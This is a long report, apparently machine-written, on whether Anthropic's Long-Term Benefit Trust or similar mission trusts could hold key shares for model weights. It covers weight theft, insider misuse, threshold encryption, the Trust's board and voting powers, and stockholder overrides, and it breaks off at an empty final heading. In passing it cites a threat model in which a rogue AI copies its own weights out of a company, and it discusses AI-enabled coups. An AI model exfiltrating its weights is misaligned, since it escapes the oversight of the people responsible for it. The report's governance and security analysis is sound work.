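# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and similar mission trusts as holders of key shares for AI model weights

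## Model weights, key shares and mission trusts

A mission trust holds governance rights in a company to keep it to a stated purpose, and gains nothing when the company's profits rise. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Such a trust could also hold part of the cryptographic key that unlocks a company's most advanced models, so that the managers alone could not open them. This is so far only a proposal, and it draws on computer security as much as on company law.

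### What there is to protect, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, has billions or more, and they are most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model, or alter it with further training, without asking the developer. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice a theft. Companies with "closed" models therefore keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send questions and receive answers.

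Outsiders have good reason to want a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and its list of possible thieves ranges from amateur hackers to nation-states. Unlike a company that sells access to a model, a thief has no customers, regulators or reputation to think about. Many safeguards are also in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

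As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. A company whose weights had been stolen might not know it, or might choose not to disclose it. Some developers commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one framework that promises to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and "eventually" for states. The framework scored zero for quantitative security thresholds because it contained none.

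People who already have access to the weights pose a different danger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that many people can reach the weights because training a large model takes many teams. Its first remedy is "least privilege", which gives each person access only if their work requires it, and only for as long as it does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how people inside an AI company could use its unreleased models to develop bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and how a rogue employee or a rogue AI could copy the weights out of the company.

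Least privilege limits what employees can do, but it does much less to limit the people who decide who gets the privileges. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) single out executives for this reason: they "often have override authority on security controls", they can pass off unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal reviews that ought to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a chief executive or chief technology officer who secretly trains a very capable model to serve that person's own interests. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, behind nation-states. These ratings are judgements, and the precedents they cite for executive misconduct (Theranos, the Volkswagen emissions fraud, Enron) all come from other industries. Locking the finished weights would also not stop an executive who had already corrupted the training, so for that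 problem they propose audits of the training data and the model.

Protecting model weights from thieves can conflict with protecting them from a company's own leaders. The usual advice for preventing theft is to let as few people as possible near the weights, but a check on leaders requires someone beyond their control who can refuse them. Keeping thieves out by giving the chief executive all the authority therefore makes it harder to guard against misuse by leaders.

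### The case for spreading control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues in detail for spreading control. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do their work would remove that check, and a small group in charge of the best systems, whether in a government or a company, could then act without much human help. Among other measures, the paper recommends that developers share access to powerful capabilities among several independent parties. Banerjee and Aarne's warning about executives is newer and narrower, and their policy recommendations (government-led attack exercises, voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing threat intelligence, and new research programmes) do not include an outside keyholder.

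Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has voiced the same worry. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" and wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported the following month, he said he was uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". Amodei did not endorse outside keyholders in either remark, and giving them a veto would go further than the scrutiny he called for.

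The argument for spreading control does not by itself favour a trust, because a government agency, a court or another company could also hold a share of the key. A mission trust gives the share to a few private individuals whom the public did not elect. Any extra keyholder is also another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or deceive, and another person to reach in an emergency. The advantage of a trust is that its trustees can be close enough to the company to understand a request while having no financial stake in the decision. That advantage disappears if the trustees owe their positions to the managers they are supposed to check, since the extra share then spreads control only formally.

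### A split key, and the legal forms behind the Trust

Encryption makes the stored weights unreadable without a key, which is a short string of digits. In a threshold scheme, software divides that key into several shares and gives one to each keyholder. A company might make five shares and require a quorum of any three holders to unlock the weights. A thief who steals two shares then learns nothing about the key, and if two holders lose their shares, the other three can still open the file. The trust's share is a check on the company only if the company's own people hold fewer shares than a quorum, because managers with three of the five could unlock the weights without the trust.

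A computer must decrypt the weights to answer a customer's question, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them at that moment. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that would itself enforce custody of the weights, but concedes that this is not a complete solution on its own. Developers can also divide the model instead of the key, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses as shared model governance. Several parties can each hold a different portion of the weights, or a developer can split every weight into shares on which the holders compute jointly.

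Anthropic, like most large US companies, is incorporated in Delaware. A public benefit corporation there is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into its founding charter, the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it acknowledged a weakness in this corporate form, which is that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The public therefore has no means of making directors act on their duty to consider its interests.

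In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the law professor and two law-firm partners who served as Anthropic's outside counsel on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's own. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, someone else must be able to, and Delaware law allows the trust's founding document to name who. Anthropic's names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, though a keyholder might one day have to refuse these same parties.

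Anthropic's Trust grew out of a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the company's 2021 investment documents. It has five trustee seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and elect their own successors. The Trust holds Class T stock, which carries no economic rights and generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed for its public share sale. Shortly before that filing, loops (2026) counted four Trust seats out of seven on the board, one of them vacant, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by 20 November 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The Trust is separate from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund of October 2026, which Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes as a wholly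 owned company that will hold Anthropic shares to fund giving.

### Electing directors and holding a key

It is unclear whether a body designed to elect directors could also be trusted with a key share, because the two jobs have less in common than they seem to. Electing directors is occasional work. Trustees look for candidates, deliberate and vote, and if they choose badly they can remove the director later. Their influence over any particular model is indirect. Anthropic wrote that the Trust could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders have incentives to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or that the models have security that can withstand a nation-state, but the directors and the managers under them would still make the decisions. Anthropic added that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day business.

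A keyholder approves or refuses each request to unlock particular weights on particular machines for a stated reason, perhaps that same night. The keyholder first has to confirm that the request is genuine and understand it. Nobody can recall a copy sent to the wrong place, and a mistaken refusal or a broken device might stop the company from serving its customers. Between requests, the share has to be kept safe from the same spies who want the weights. How often the trustees would have to act depends on what the key unlocks. If the company needed them every time it started a server, they would be deeply involved in the daily business that Anthropic meant to keep them out of. If it needed them only to move a full copy of the weights elsewhere, they might act a few times a year.

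Someone can therefore be excellent at choosing directors but ineffective as a keyholder. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment as a trustee Anthropic (2026) announced in January, is a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. That experience prepares him well to judge whether directors are honouring a mission, but it does not show whether the Trust has a safe, a spare device and someone on call overnight. Conversely, a firm of security specialists could guard a share perfectly and still be unsuited to deciding when to withhold it.

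No AI company has publicly disclosed giving a key share to an outside trust. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect directors and receive notice of certain major actions. The lawyers Morley and colleagues described the same powers that year and added that the Trust could request information and resources from the company. Neither description mentions a key. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, as loops notes, so a private arrangement is possible, though nothing published points to one.

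*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the nearest precedent. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, helped Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute test a model on biology questions that the institute wanted to keep secret. The model and the questions both went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Neither side saw the other's material, and each could approve or deny every computation the test required. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial shows that a company and an outside body can share technical control over a model, at least briefly. However, the institute's veto applied only to that evaluation, so it had no say over what Anthropic did with the same weights on its own machines. The method also still had to be scaled up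 for the largest models.

### Five tests for a keyholder

Five tests help in judging whether Anthropic's Trust, or another like it, could serve as a holder of key shares for model weights. A trust has to pass all five, because strength on one does not make up for failure on another. For example, trustees whom nobody can remove are little help if they have lost the device that stores their key share.

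- Formal power. The trust needs legal authority to hold a share and to refuse to use it, and the company has to be bound by the refusal. A right to elect directors, or to hear about a decision in advance, falls short of that.
- Insulation. This is the question of whether founders, managers or investors can remove the trustees, overrule them or go round them after an unwelcome refusal. Going round them might be as simple as keeping a second copy of the weights under a different key.
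- Choice of trustees. It matters who picks them, whom the pickers must consult, and what the trustees have done so far when the company wanted something. Anthropic's board chose the first five. The trustees now choose, after hearing the views of the directors and the chief executive.
- Legal mandate. Trustees need written instructions on when to use the share and when to withhold it, along with some protection if they follow those instructions and somebody sues. A purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity could justify either answer to most requests.
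- Ability to operate a key. The trust needs secure devices and backups, a way to check that a request is real, technical advice that does not come only from the company, and enough people to answer in time. It also needs money for all this from a source that cannot cut it off in the middle of a dispute.

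## Establishing what Anthropic's Trust can decide

The Trust's influence over model weights depends on how the directors it appoints vote, and on whether managers wait for the vote. Its other rights only let the trustees hear about certain decisions and comment on them.

### Class T stock and the four seats

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. The stock's votes count only for the Trust's own seats, so the number of shares doesn't matter. The Trust had 1,000 shares until September 2026, when an amendment to the certificate of incorporation combined them into one, as loops noted.

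The Trust's share of the board grew in stages. In the first half of 2024 it elected one of five directors, with a second seat due that July and a third, which would give it a majority, in November. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version of the charter, the phase-in would end on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The third seat was due two and a half years before the 2027 date, so the fundraising condition evidently determined the timing.

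The trustees took much longer to use that right than to acquire it. Their appointees first outnumbered the other directors on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which then had seven members. The majority lasted 38 days, until Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's seats by loops's count, resigned on 22 May. His seat was still empty on 7 October.

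The Trust kept its power over its own board seats after the November listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed the sale of 1,127,000,000 Class A shares, but Class A stockholders have no vote on the Class T directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) still counted four of the seven seats as the Trust's on the day trading began, in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The founders normally choose who fills the other three through their Class F share.

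Two details could narrow the Trust's power to elect directors. Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, which leaves room for exceptions. The September certificate also refers to a Voting Agreement, and loops infers from the wording that the Trust is a party to it. That agreement was private at the time, and loops says it might commit the Trust to appointing directors in certain ways.

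The agreement governing the Trust was also private when loops wrote, but Anthropic made it public less than three weeks later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the October registration statement, and five charter and bylaw documents as exhibits 3.1 to 3.5. Anthropic (2026) referred investors to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks that managed the sale, for the final prospectus. These texts are a better basis for drafting a custody arrangement than this report's accounts of the Trust's finer powers, which are second-hand. The notice right and the tie-break rule come from loops' reading of a certificate that predates the listing, and the limits on management authority come from a commentator's summary of the registration statement.

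### Notice before a model changes hands

The closest existing link between the Trust and the weights is a right to advance notice. As loops reads the September certificate, Anthropic has to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The purpose, loops presumes, is to let the Trust act through its directors if it objects. This is a paraphrase of the clause, and a keyholder could learn most of what it needs to know from the exact wording.

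When the company must notify the Trust depends on what counts as a transfer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. To run a model on a supplier's machines, the company has to put a copy of the weights there. If each such copy were a transfer, the trustees would receive notices routinely and might stop reading them closely. If the clause covers only a sale or a licence, the company could place weights in a new supplier's data centre without telling the Trust. Two examples are weak evidence, but the other one, a change in who owns most of the shares, makes the narrower meaning somewhat more likely, since selling the best model and selling the company are both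 ways of disposing of the business.

"Sufficiently capable" raises a similar problem. The threshold could be an amount of computing used in training, a score on a test or somebody's judgement. If managers make that judgement, they also decide whether they must notify the Trust. A fixed number would be harder to dispute, but it would go out of date as models improved and might eventually cover every model the company makes.

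The length of the notice also matters, as does the penalty for failing to give it. The trustees could take advice and the board could meet within a week, but not within an hour. If the company gave no notice, a court might later declare the deal void, but the recipient could still have a copy of the weights.

Even a broad notice clause would miss some of the worst cases. An executive who secretly ran an unreleased model on Anthropic's own machines, or trained it further there, would not have transferred anything. Banerjee and Aarne warn about this kind of abuse by executives.

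The trustees have other ways to learn what the company is doing. They can ask for information, as Morley and colleagues described in 2023. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, Anthropic has also consulted the Trust on policy changes and sent it reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Those reports are useful background for a keyholder, but they concern the decision to let customers use a model, and the company can release a closed model without moving its weights.

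### What the Trust cannot order

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement explicitly denies the Trust and its trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The Trust also has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, so it could not vote down a merger at a stockholders' meeting. Besides choosing directors, the Trust can only give advice. When it appointed Cuéllar, Anthropic described the Trust's work as selecting board members and advising the board and the company's leaders. A trustee may advise the chief executive against sending weights to a particular partner, but the chief executive may send them anyway.

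The trustees also cannot tell their appointees how to vote. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the corporation, whoever elected them. A Class T director who thinks a transfer is good for Anthropic, under the three-way balance required of a public benefit corporation, ought to vote for it even if all five trustees object. The trustees can then remove the director, and the prospect of removal may have some influence on the vote, but it gives them less direct control than a veto would.

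The courts are unlikely to settle such a disagreement. Delaware's safe harbour for directors of public benefit corporations protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and did not decide something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) describes a ruling of 29 July that applied the rule to a change of control for the first time. Stockholders had sued over a financing deal that gave two lenders control of MPower Financing. The court dismissed the case because the stockholders had not alleged enough to overcome the safe harbour. It also held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to get the highest sale price, but left open whether judges might examine some sales more strictly.

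This protection gives directors who refuse a lucrative transfer of weights on safety grounds a good defence against stockholders who wanted the money. It protects them about as well if they approve the transfer after reading the same papers. The law therefore allows Class T directors to refuse a transfer but does not require them to.

A decision about weights might not reach the board. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas interviewed for the article, could not recall any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. If managers can approve a release themselves, they may also be able to approve a transfer of weights, unless the notice clause or an internal policy brings it to the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its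 S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. That seems a fair description of its formal powers, which would be much the same if Anthropic were in another industry.

### Counting the votes

With every seat filled, the Class T directors can outvote the other three by 4 to 3 if they vote together. With one of their seats vacant, the board can split 3 to 3. The September certificate, as loops reads it, lets the chief executive break a tie if they are also a director and have no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was a director. He probably could not break a tie over a deal in which he had a personal stake, but an ordinary disagreement about where to send a model would not be a conflict of interest.

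The table assumes that the three directors whom the Trust did not elect all favour a transfer of weights, and that a motion needs a majority of the directors who vote.

| Directors voting | Motion to approve the transfer | Motion to forbid the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, with all four Class T directors against the transfer | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes, 4 to 3 |
| Seven, with one Class T director in favour of the transfer | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 4 |
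| Six, with three Class T directors against, and a chief executive who favours the transfer breaks the tie | Passes | Fails |
| Six, with three Class T directors against, and no tie-break rule | Fails, 3 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 3 |

If one of the Trust's seats is empty, its directors thus lose a vote they would otherwise win, provided the tie-break rule applies and the chief executive opposes them. Without the rule, a tied vote stops the transfer if managers need the board's approval, but lets it through if they may go ahead unless the board forbids it. Explicitly requiring board approval to move a full copy of the weights would therefore help the Trust whenever it was a director short.

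It is unconfirmed whether the tie-break survived the listing. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the sale closed. Rijo noted that Anthropic had filed the certificate again, and found no substantive change in the governance structure between the October registration statement and the amendment of 2 November. However, that comparison does not go back to September. Until someone checks the certificate now in force, it is safest to assume that the chief executive still wins a tie.

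The Trust can escape this problem by filling its seats, as loops urged it to do. No other party has to vote for the new director. Keeping all four seats filled is probably the easiest way for the trustees to increase their influence over the weights, and it needs no new legal power.

### From an objection to a halted transfer

Suppose Anthropic's managers agree to send a full copy of their strongest model to a business partner, and one trustee believes the partner cannot keep it safe. The trustee first has to learn of the plan. If the notice clause applies, the company tells the Trust in advance. Otherwise the trustee depends on a director or an employee to mention it. The trustees then have to agree on a response under the voting rules in the trust agreement.

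The trustees take the objection to the Class T directors and must persuade them that it is right for the company. One of those directors then asks for a board meeting, and the bylaws determine who may call one and how quickly. At the meeting, the objectors need four of the seven votes. If a Trust seat is vacant, they need all three remaining Class T directors and one of the others. If they win the vote, the board instructs the managers, who still have to carry out the instruction.

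If one of the Class T directors sides with management, the trustees can remove that director and elect another. In ordinary times a seat can stay empty for months, as one did for the 138 days between Kreps's resignation and loops' post, but trustees with a willing candidate could presumably act within days in an emergency. The replacement would need time to study the matter, since the safe harbour protects only informed decisions. A long enough fight would also give the Trust's opponents time to organise, and Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

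Copying the weights is far quicker than any of this. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can send in about 27 minutes. Managers who defied the board would risk dismissal and a lawsuit, but neither would recover the copied weights.

Under the present arrangement, a transfer goes ahead unless enough people act in time to stop it. A key share would reverse that default. If nobody could decrypt a full copy without the Trust's share, the partner might receive the file but could not use it until the trustees agreed. A trustee who was unavailable or undecided would hold up the transfer by not answering. This power would be much stronger than any described in the published accounts of the Trust.

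The Class T directors might be able to create such a power themselves. With four votes, they could adopt a policy that no full copy of a frontier model leaves Anthropic's control without the Trust's share. Four votes could also repeal the policy, so it would protect the weights only while the Trust kept its seats filled and its directors agreed.

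## Checking whether investors can overrule or end the Trust

Stockholders may be able to repeal the Trust itself, which would go further than four directors repealing a board policy. The arrangement has included a way for stockholders to do this since 2023, and any trustee considering refusing a request for the weights would know about it. The risk depends on who holds the votes, which changed with the November 2026 listing.

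### Three routes to an amendment

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone, without the trustees' consent. The same rules covered the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the Trust and the company.

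The route through the directors has closed, because the Trust now has the right to elect a majority of them. The time limit makes sense because the trustees and the directors they chose could otherwise have rewritten the rules without the stockholders. The other two routes had no time limit. A lawsuit to enforce the trust holds the trustees to the existing rules rather than changing them.

Morley and colleagues called the stockholders' power to overrule the trustees a kind of failsafe. They wrote that the required supermajority would grow as experience accumulated and the technology became more powerful, but did not give the percentages.

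### From 75% to 85%

The percentages became public in 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who follows AI companies' safety practices, obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware. It gave two ways to approve a change to the Trust's rights. One required a majority of founders' stock and a separate majority of preferred stock, which investors had bought in private funding rounds. The other required 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own Class T stock. This threshold was to rise to 85% in November 2025, a year after the Trust's board rights had fully phased in. The Financial Times has also reported a threshold of 85%.

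The combination of class votes could have been much easier to meet than the near-unanimity that an 85% requirement suggests. The founders and the larger investors might have assembled the necessary majorities even if many smaller stockholders objected.

The 2024 certificate also required at least 75% of the board to approve changes to its provisions on the Trust. On a board of seven that means six directors, so at least three of the four Class T directors would have to agree to weaken the Trust that elected them, and the trustees could remove any who seemed likely to agree. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust well against changes to the certificate once it elected a majority. He was less sure about the trust agreement, which was private and might be possible to change without the board. He also found a clause that, read literally, stopped the company from reducing the Trust's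 powers for as long as Class T stock existed. He could not reconcile it with the rest of the certificate and suspected that he had misunderstood it.

Two years later, loops read the September 2026 certificate and found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, and presumed that a large majority of stockholders could use it.

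These readings are compatible. Anthropic amended the certificate between the two readings and may have moved or dropped the old threshold. The two readers were also looking for different things. A clause that sets the support needed for an amendment limits the stockholders' power, and loops was looking for a clause that grants it.

Such a power is more worrying for a keyholder if it is in the trust agreement. Stockholders who could not change the Class T stock might still use the agreement to replace the trustees or rewrite their instructions. The Trust would still elect directors and hold its share of the key, but different people would decide when to use that share.

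### What the listing documents settle

On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, still described the Trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement. The filing also set out who would vote on what.

The founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Class A stock, which the public can buy, has the other 49.9%, however many shares exist. Class N stock normally has no vote. The Trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so the passage of time alone will not end the Trust.

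The filing also describes Class E stock, which lets employees vote on a few specified matters. These presumably include the joint override by founders and employees that Mowshowitz found in the filing. If that override is now the only way to overrule the Trust, outside investors can neither end the Trust nor stop the founders and employees from ending it. If the older supermajority route is also still available, the investors' votes still count.

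How much investors' votes count depends on whether the Class F share is counted too. Anthropic gives that share 50.1% of the vote on matters submitted to stockholders "generally", which might not include a vote to change the Trust. The 2024 definition of voting power does not help much because it predates the Class F share. It left out only non-voting preferred and Class T stock, so if the company kept that wording, the new share would probably count. Anyone drafting a custody arrangement should take the answer from the amendment clause and the definition of voting power in the trust agreement, exhibit 99.1.

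### The override arithmetic

In the first scenario, ending the Trust takes 85% of all votes, and the Class F share counts for its usual 50.1%. Investors who owned every Class A share would have 49.9%, which is 35.1 points too few to end the Trust without the founders.

The founders could not do it alone either. They would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from Class A stock:

34.9 ÷ 49.9 ≈ 0.70

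They would need about 70% of the Class A votes. Under the older 75% threshold, they would have needed just under half. Opponents could block the change with slightly more than 15 percentage points, or about 30% of the Class A votes.

If the threshold counts all outstanding votes, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the Trust. If 80% of Class A shares were voted, the founders would need the support of about 87% of them. That might be difficult at a listed company with many small holders, but large funds usually vote.

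The founders also own ordinary stock. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion for all seven. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, so the founders' ordinary stock is about a tenth of the company. Because at least a third of all shares are non-voting Class N, that tenth carries about 15% of the Class A vote, or about seven percentage points of the total vote. Counting those votes, the founders would need about 65% of everyone else's votes instead of 70%. These figures are approximate because they mix counts from before and after the share sale.

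If the threshold leaves out the Class F share, investors could instead end the Trust with 85% of the Class A votes, and the founders' 15% would be just about enough to stop them. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so they could lose the power to do so, although giving shares away does not always mean giving up the votes. Rijo found in the listing exhibits that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

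Investors could also gain influence if the founders disagreed. When no majority of founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 85% of Class A votes favoured ending the Trust, 85% of the Class F votes would too, and the motion would reach the threshold. The same 85% of Class A votes would be enough if the Class F share had lapsed, which happens once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

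| Rule for ending the Trust | Investors without the founders | Founders who want to end it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of all votes, with Class F at 50.1% | Cannot reach the threshold | Need about 70% of Class A votes, including their own |
| 85% of all votes, with Class F following the Class A split | Need 85% of Class A votes | Have no agreed position |
| 85% of Class A votes only | Need 85% of Class A votes | Need 85% of Class A votes, including their own |
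| Founders and employees together | Have no say | Need the employees |

On the first count, the Trust is well protected from outside investors as long as the founders want to keep it. It is much less protected in a dispute with the founders, who would start with more than half of the votes needed to reach the threshold. Most requests that a keyholder might refuse would come from the managers, and two of the founders are Anthropic's chief executive and president.

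### Why the largest outside investors have no vote

According to the prospectus figures in Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, all of it in Class N shares. Seven companies, including Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, also received Class N shares when they bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public one. Anthropic describes Class N holders as mainly strategic business partners. They share in the profits the same way Class A holders do, but their shares would not normally count towards a stockholder override.

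Early critics of the Trust worried that Amazon and Google might hold most of the votes needed for a supermajority. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that neither company held voting shares, so their stock would not count in any vote to rewrite the Trust's rules. Class N continues that policy, so the vote excludes two companies that supply Anthropic with computing and could gain a great deal from access to its models.

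However, this protection generally ends when a holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, because the Class N share then becomes a voting Class A share. If Amazon and Google sold all their shares this way, the number of voting shares would rise by roughly two-fifths. The Class F share would keep its 50.1% of the vote, because Class A stock as a whole is capped at 49.9%, but the founders' ordinary stock would fall from about 15% of the Class A vote to between 10% and 11%. Under a rule that counted only Class A votes, the founders would then lose their block.

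Someone could also collect voting shares to change the Trust. Under the 2024 certificate, the Trust had five calendar days to respond before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a 2% trigger, though he did not know how much that would burden the company. The founders now hold 50.1% of the voting power, so a buyer could own every Class A share without reaching half. A clause with the old trigger would therefore not alert the Trust to someone collecting shares from ordinary investors.

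Class N stock also keeps any votes required by law. Delaware law generally lets holders of a class of stock vote on charter amendments that would worsen that class's rights. This could matter if the company reorganised its stock, but it is not a general right to vote on the Trust.

### Whether the threat alone restrains the trustees

Stein-Perlman's main criticism in 2024 was that the Trust might be powerless. He argued that nothing Anthropic had published showed that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. The stockholders might never need to use their power, because trustees who expected to lose their positions might avoid provoking them. Because Anthropic had not disclosed the details, he inferred that they would look bad. He objected to this secrecy but did not argue that the Trust should be as strong as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need to intervene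 if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

An Anthropic employee replied to critics online that the Trust's right to appoint a majority of directors could not change without the Trust's approval, except through some "extremely difficult amendments". The employee also complained that outside commentators had badly misunderstood who owned which kinds of stock. The certificate's requirement of 85%, or even 75%, supports the word "difficult" because it is far above the simple majority that decides most stockholder votes. But Stein-Perlman was asking about that exception, and critics could not check the trust agreement's terms on it until October 2026.

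Another participant in the same discussion accepted that the Trust had strong legal power but doubted that it had much in practice. The participant's evidence included the 2024 Time article, which paraphrased Israel as assuring investors that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. At OpenAI, a board with a safety mission had dismissed the chief executive and then taken him back. Investors and employees who hear that trustees cannot do anything so drastic may be more willing to resist when trustees try. The staff member said the article was materially wrong in several ways.

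The failsafe has academic support. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, studied Anthropic, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent directors fought its owner, Unilever. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, they argue that mission guardians whom investors cannot easily remove may harm the investors and defeat their own mission. The guardians can push too far, provoke retaliation and end up with less influence than they had before.

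Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried told Gioino that this constrains the trustees because they "don't want to be thrown out". He thought they could push the company in a certain direction, but expected them to back off if investors strongly opposed their plans. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this at Anthropic.

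Fried and Stein-Perlman both expect the possibility of removal to make the trustees more cautious, but they disagree about whether that is good. Fried has a reasonable case for a body that elects directors. Trustees who must keep the support of most stockholders can still choose careful directors, and a compromise over one seat doesn't change the others.

A keyholder's refusals are harder to compromise on, because a buyer either receives weights it can use or does not. The refusals that matter most are also likely to cost stockholders the most, such as blocking a sale that would have made them a great deal of money. Stockholders would then have a common reason to vote together, which would make 85% easier to reach. Trustees who follow Fried's advice and back off would be giving way in the case for which the company gave them a share of the key.

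However, some power to end the arrangement seems necessary. Trustees could wrongly withhold a key share through negligence or under a foreign government's influence. If nobody could replace them, the company would probably refuse to give them a share, or would keep a second copy of the weights under another key. The advisers' failsafe is a sensible starting point for such a power.

Fried described investors as the people with the power to end the Trust, but he was writing before the listing. If the Class F share counts towards the threshold, investors now need the founders' agreement to end it. The founders could use this failsafe, which was meant to protect stockholders from trustees, if they had enough support. The trustees would then have less reason to fear stock market investors and more reason to stay on good terms with the founders, whose requests they might have to refuse.

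The trustees would have some protection because a vote takes time. A listed company has to call a meeting or collect written consents, and opponents can campaign or go to court in the meantime. An override would therefore be useful to managers who could wait two months, but of little use to those who wanted the weights immediately. After the Trust ended, someone would still need to get the key share from the trustees, who might hand it over, resist or destroy it. A custody agreement could require the share to go to another outside keyholder if the Trust ended, so that stockholders could dismiss the trustees without giving the managers the share.

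### Pressure that needs no vote

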